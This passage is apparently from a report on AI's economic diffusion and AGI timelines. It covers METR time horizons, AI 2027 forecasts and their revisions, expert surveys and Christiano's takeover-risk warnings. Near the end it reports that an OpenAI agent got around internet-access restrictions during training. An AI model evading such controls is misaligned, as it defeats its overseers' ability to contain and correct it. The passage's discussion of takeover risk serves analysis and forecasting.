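| Technology | Start of commercial use | Years of largest measured effect | Approximate delay |
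|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1776, Watt's engine | 1850–1870 | 75–95 years |
| Electricity (United States) | 1882, Edison's power stations | 1920s | 40–45 years |
| Computers (United States) | 1951, first commercial machines | 1995–2004 | 45–55 years |
| Computers, counted from the microprocessor | 1971 | 1995–2004 | 25–35 years |

Whether these delays are getting shorter depends on when each technology is said to have begun. People sometimes argue that they are, so AI's should be shorter still. The delays do shorten if the computer age began with the microprocessor, but not if it began with the first commercial machines. AI's start could likewise be dated to ChatGPT in 2022, the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012 or the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s. Anyone who chooses the starting dates after seeing the results can find almost any trend, as with Modis's milestones.

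The computer boom is also an example of a temporary rise in productivity growth. Nine years of faster growth left American workers about 14% more productive than they would otherwise have been, and the growth rate then returned to its old level. An AI boom of the same size would be a major economic event but not a decisive step.

### Is AI spreading like a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this history. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the spread of those products through the economy, which all happen at different speeds. A company can train a much better model in a few months, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and a hospital or law firm may need many years to reorganise around it. They count electricity and the internet as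 normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean that AI will have a small effect.

They see limits even on invention. Researchers tend to crowd into popular approaches, so even a large number of papers can leave a better idea unexplored. The obvious reply is that AI research hardly depends on the slow spread of technology through society. An AI company can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready, with no customers to persuade and few outside rules to satisfy. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is already happening. If it continues, the first of the three stages could speed up enormously while the third barely changed, widening the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it.

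Narayanan and Kapoor think product development is slower because developers have to learn from real use. Self-driving cars could handle most roads years before companies removed the driver, because the dangerous failures were rare and engineers could find them only by driving millions of miles. AI can write much of a new product's code, so this stage should speed up where mistakes do little harm. On GitHub, many times more code has so far led to only about 30% more releases. In medicine or transport, faster programming does little to shorten the time needed to show that a product is safe.

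Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-warning tool that many American hospitals bought from the software company Epic. In an independent test, it missed two thirds of the cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is reasonable.

Critics object most strongly to the claim about the last stage, that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change. A survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% of people three years after IBM launched its first PC. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project write that doctors and lawyers, who should be among the most cautious users, often start using AI before their employers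 have decided on a policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. In the same survey, people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, so anyone who bought one probably meant to use it a lot, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing. AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use. The Census and McKinsey figures fit this reply fairly well, since they show use growing quickly and reported benefits growing little. However, the survey of working hours is from 2024, and today's agents can work for hours on their own.

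The most important difference from electricity may be that AI can help companies adopt it. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors, and few engineers and architects understood the new layout. An AI agent can already connect old software systems, rewrite a company's procedures and answer employees' questions about the change. If a shortage of expertise is what delays adoption, AI should shorten the delay considerably.

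Lack of expertise caused only part of the delay that David described, though, because owners also waited while their old buildings still worked. AI can't make a company write off a warehouse that still works, persuade a regulator to accept less evidence or decide who is liable when an automated decision harms someone. New firms can avoid some of these problems by designing everything around AI from the start, just as new factories were the first to benefit fully from electric motors. But new firms still need years to win customers from established ones, and in some professions they need licences that only people can hold.

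### How far the comparison reaches

An economist who saw little effect from electricity in 1900, or from computers in 1987, would have been wrong to conclude that none was coming. Weak productivity figures four years after ChatGPT are therefore compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, with a boom like that of the 1990s, or with something much larger.

Supporters of the normal view make a second historical argument, about the size of AI's eventual effect. Charles Jones observes that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electric lighting, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Several of these technologies also automated parts of research. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could transform many industries and still only help maintain that rate.

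That record starts in 1870, however, after the one acceleration that everyone agrees on. Income per person grew much more slowly in Britain in the eighteenth century than in the nineteenth, and a record starting in 1700 would show the growth rate rising to a new level and staying there. By Crafts's figures, steam contributed too little and too late to have caused the rise on its own, so growth has accelerated decisively at least once without any single machine being the cause.

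Every technology in the comparison also left most invention and management to people. The record is therefore a good guide to AI that people use as a tool, but a poor guide to AI that could do whole jobs unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with some of their leading critics from the AI Futures Project, both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until such systems existed, and that this would change if companies built and deployed them in the next few years. They still disagree about how soon that could happen, and the history of dynamos doesn't help answer that question.

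## Forecasts of the next few years and their record

Forecasters extend benchmark trends, build models of AI research and survey panels of experts to estimate when AI could do whole jobs. Estimates published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Different definitions explain some of that spread, but most of it comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

### Extending the time horizon

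The simplest method is to assume that METR's time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so a one-month horizon was about 3.4 doublings away.

The last column of the table starts from the rounded, second-hand figure of a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves about 2.1 doublings.

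| Doubling time | One month, starting from 16 hours in March 2026 | One month, starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Four months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| 207 days (close to the pace of 2019–2025) | Early 2028 | November 2027 |

The starting value is uncertain because METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months from March 2026, that range puts the one-month date anywhere between August 2026 and November 2027.

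A model with a 50% horizon of one month would fail half of its month-long tasks. Under the logistic formula with a *β* of 1, reaching an 80% success rate on those tasks takes two more doublings of the horizon, which moves the forecast date from spring 2027 to about the start of 2028.

Even that would not amount to doing a job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while an employee also has to decide what is worth doing, remember what went wrong last month and work with colleagues. Naam estimated that the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI was about 16 minutes in autumn 2026. It would have to double 9.3 times to reach a month of work. At four months per doubling, that would happen in late 2029, but Naam found that the horizon for these tasks was growing more slowly.

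Nobody knows how long the trend will last either. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) guess, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. The fast trend in time horizons began in 2024, so by this rule it would hold until about 2029. They also extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They give this projection some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but they note that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

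### The milestones in AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021 and then worked at OpenAI until 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the 2021 forecast as close enough to events that a reader could mistake it for a slightly garbled history. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has one of the best records in RAND's forecasting programme.

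In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI takes over all the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. Readers can choose between two endings, and appendices give the numerical forecasts behind the story.

A story as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong in many places. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. He had to choose some goals, and every alternative was also unlikely.

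The group's forecasts use several milestones, which news reports often treat as the same thing.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman coder | It matches a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous |
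| Superhuman AI researcher | It does all AI research, with judgment as good as the best human researcher's |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | It exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario, but by publication his was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) distinguish the most likely year from the median, the date by which they think the forecast event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 5% to 2030 and smaller chances to many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but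 the median is the end of 2030. The Guardian and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, so they reported a much larger change of mind than had taken place.

The next table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median forecasts for TED-AI, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as they defined it at the time. The 2018 figure is inferred from a related forecast.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
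|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo's had already made most of its shift by 2021, so the two close collaborators reached similar dates but revised their forecasts largely at different times. Such large revisions are a reason to treat any single forecast year as provisional.

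### Why the dates moved later

The AI Futures Project replaced its original model in December 2025. With all inputs at their median values, the expected date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Kokotajlo and his co-authors break down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the programming | 2 years |
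| New estimates of how time horizons grow, and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The original model implicitly set *β* to zero in the standard research equation, which means that AI research doesn't get harder. Under that assumption, an AI that doubled the pace of software progress would keep it doubled indefinitely. A programming mistake also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model, and much less from disappointing results in 2025.

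The new model starts with METR's time horizons and estimates when AI could do all of a company's programming. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Once AI does all the research, progress can speed up or slow down, as in the models of self-improvement discussed earlier. In the median case, better taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

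The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the horizon trend. Kokotajlo prefers a curve that bends upward, reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. Switching to a plain exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using a recent doubling time of about four months moved the prediction earlier, to 2030.

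It is also unclear how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at four months per doubling.

### Why they moved earlier again

By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier instead of later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year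 and a half earlier.

In August the group added a method that avoids choosing a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

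The result depends heavily on the current uplift. The table keeps his other two estimates fixed and compares his uplift figure with his lower bound, from METR's second trial, and with the average reported by Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings still needed | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (lower bound) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
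| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

A third method extrapolates revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been biased toward their existing views.

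METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. According to the AI Futures Project's November update, which thezvi quotes, all its authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that benchmark trends then showed.

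That is a large revision to base on a report whose most informative evidence is redacted. The revision also depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which METR called very uncertain. thezvi, who found the report unsurprising, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing about the same pace, so anyone who drastically revised a forecast in November should have done so months earlier.

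### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued that AI takeoff would be gradual, also said he expected AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the three Hinton Lectures in which he explained why. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke only for himself. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

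BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in his second lecture he described a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

In a November 2026 podcast, Paul Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce AI much better than people at almost everything. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the host's summary, which gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Christiano's figures for takeover and for powerful AI are for different events, since people might build such AI and keep control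 of it.

His argument relies partly on mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He argues that machine learning is similar enough for the same to happen there, though he concedes that it is messier than mathematics and requires more compute. METR's seven public series on algorithms, the part of machine learning most comparable to mathematics, had shown no clear acceleration by August, so as far as outsiders can tell, a similar surge had not yet begun there.

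### What the surveys ask

Surveys cover a much wider range of people than these small groups, and respondents mostly predict later dates. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 forecasters about progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Most of the forecasters with experience in AI had five years or less.

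In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compares its panel of experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, combines its users' forecasts.

| Survey | People asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
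| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | 421 volunteers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
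| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The wording of AI Impacts' two questions may have greatly affected the answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers' median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Their answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that most experts haven't thought much about these forecasts.

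But the AI Digest and AI Impacts used the same definition for their earlier milestone, and their medians differ by 17 years. The AI Digest ran its survey later, after some impressive new models had come out, but it also recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. People who already expect AI to matter soon are more likely to respond to those.

Definitions explain only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI that can do only AI research might arrive a few years before one that can do every office job. Metaculus's two milestones differ by about four years, and the later one also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires an AI to beat nine professionals in ten, is no more demanding than TED-AI, which requires it to match top experts. The AI Futures Project gave TED-AI roughly even odds of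 arriving before 2028, more than twenty years before the experts' median.

The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed, so the implied chance by 2050 is half of that, about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only after 2050. The experts answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Those findings may have changed some minds, but a single report seems unlikely to close a gap of two decades.

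### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2025 survey gives the clearest recent comparison between forecasts and results. The figures below are for the end of 2025, with the AI companies' revenue given as a yearly rate at that time.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
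| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted benchmark results quite well and greatly underestimated only those for computer security. They badly underestimated revenue, even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many had expected it to double or triple. The AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. They overestimated public concern, partly because some expected AI to disrupt jobs much more than it did.

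Respondents also underestimated how much AI would help with dangerous weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar threats to "high", which it did. Many had judged, apparently correctly, that AI wouldn't invent a truly new threat, but they didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those with longer timelines, but the small difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. One year of benchmark results therefore gives little reason to trust either side's forecasts for the following decade. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how well those scores reflect the ability to do real work.

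Longer records contain many underestimates. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was much higher.

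Forecasts of human-level AI have more often been too early than too late. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. It also records a forecast that gave an OpenAI reasoning model a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, so the forecast was wrong about the date and fairly close about the capability.

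Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this prediction to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. It expected that by early 2027 AI would instead make research engineering about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a person a full working day. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that success rate on day-long tasks in METR's benchmark, although real tasks inside a company are harder.

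In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimate that measurable progress went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

| What AI 2027 predicted for 2025 | What happened |
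|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| Coding agents become more useful but remain unreliable | Broadly correct |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |

The grade for time horizons depends on whether one corrects a mistake in the original forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the corrected forecast but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group first published. Graders who choose the corrected curve after seeing the results risk favoring their own forecast, though Lifland and Kokotajlo give both figures.

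By August 2026 they estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario had China bringing its AI companies under central control in mid-2026, which had not happened. AI was also less prominent in surveys of public concern than they had expected, which they call their biggest error. In November they calculated from METR's findings that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison has a wide margin of error, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3 times, and at that level AI's contribution would probably be behind the scenario.

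Another well-known forecast, *Situational Awareness*, said in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the forecast's eight major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would become less important. Like AI 2027's error about China, it concerned how companies and countries would behave.

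Some sceptics suspect wishful thinking behind all such dates. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology just before they were likely to die. The writer Kevin Kelly generalised this as the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict breakthroughs within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* by comparing predicted dates for human-level AI with the predictors' life expectancies, and found no sign of the pattern. Many predictions did place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the predictor's age. Today's shortest forecasts put it much less than 15 years away, so neither pattern explains them.

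### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many of the forecasts with the earliest dates describe what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. The AI Futures Project was vague about this until August 2026, when it said that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Patel's one-in-three figure for Christiano also assumes no slowdown. By contrast, survey respondents who are asked when something will happen have to judge for themselves how much to allow for new laws, accidents and deliberate pauses.

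The possibility of a slowdown can noticeably lower a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if development continues at full speed, and a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 40%. Only a near-certain slowdown would bring that forecast close to those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, so different assumptions about pauses explain little of the disagreement.

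Companies paused some work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until late that month. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. But by early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Pauses of a few weeks at one company would move the dates in the extrapolation by less than one doubling time.

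Some proposals would slow progress for much longer. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. His second essay, according to thezvi, set out five elements of AI legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken alone. OpenAI suggested tracking how well its models predict text before they receive any further training, so that companies and governments could see how fast capabilities were rising. The AI Futures Project and Christiano want a slowdown, although Christiano worries that someone could steal powerful systems while their developers delayed releasing them. President Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI, and no binding agreement on pace exists.

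If these warnings succeed, they will also make the forecasts harder to grade. If a year passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters may have been wrong about the technology, or companies may have slowed down because they heeded the warnings. To tell which, forecasters would have to state in advance what they expect under a slowdown of a given size. The AI Futures Project's August model can do part of this, because it simulates how long a new model takes to train when a company has less compute.
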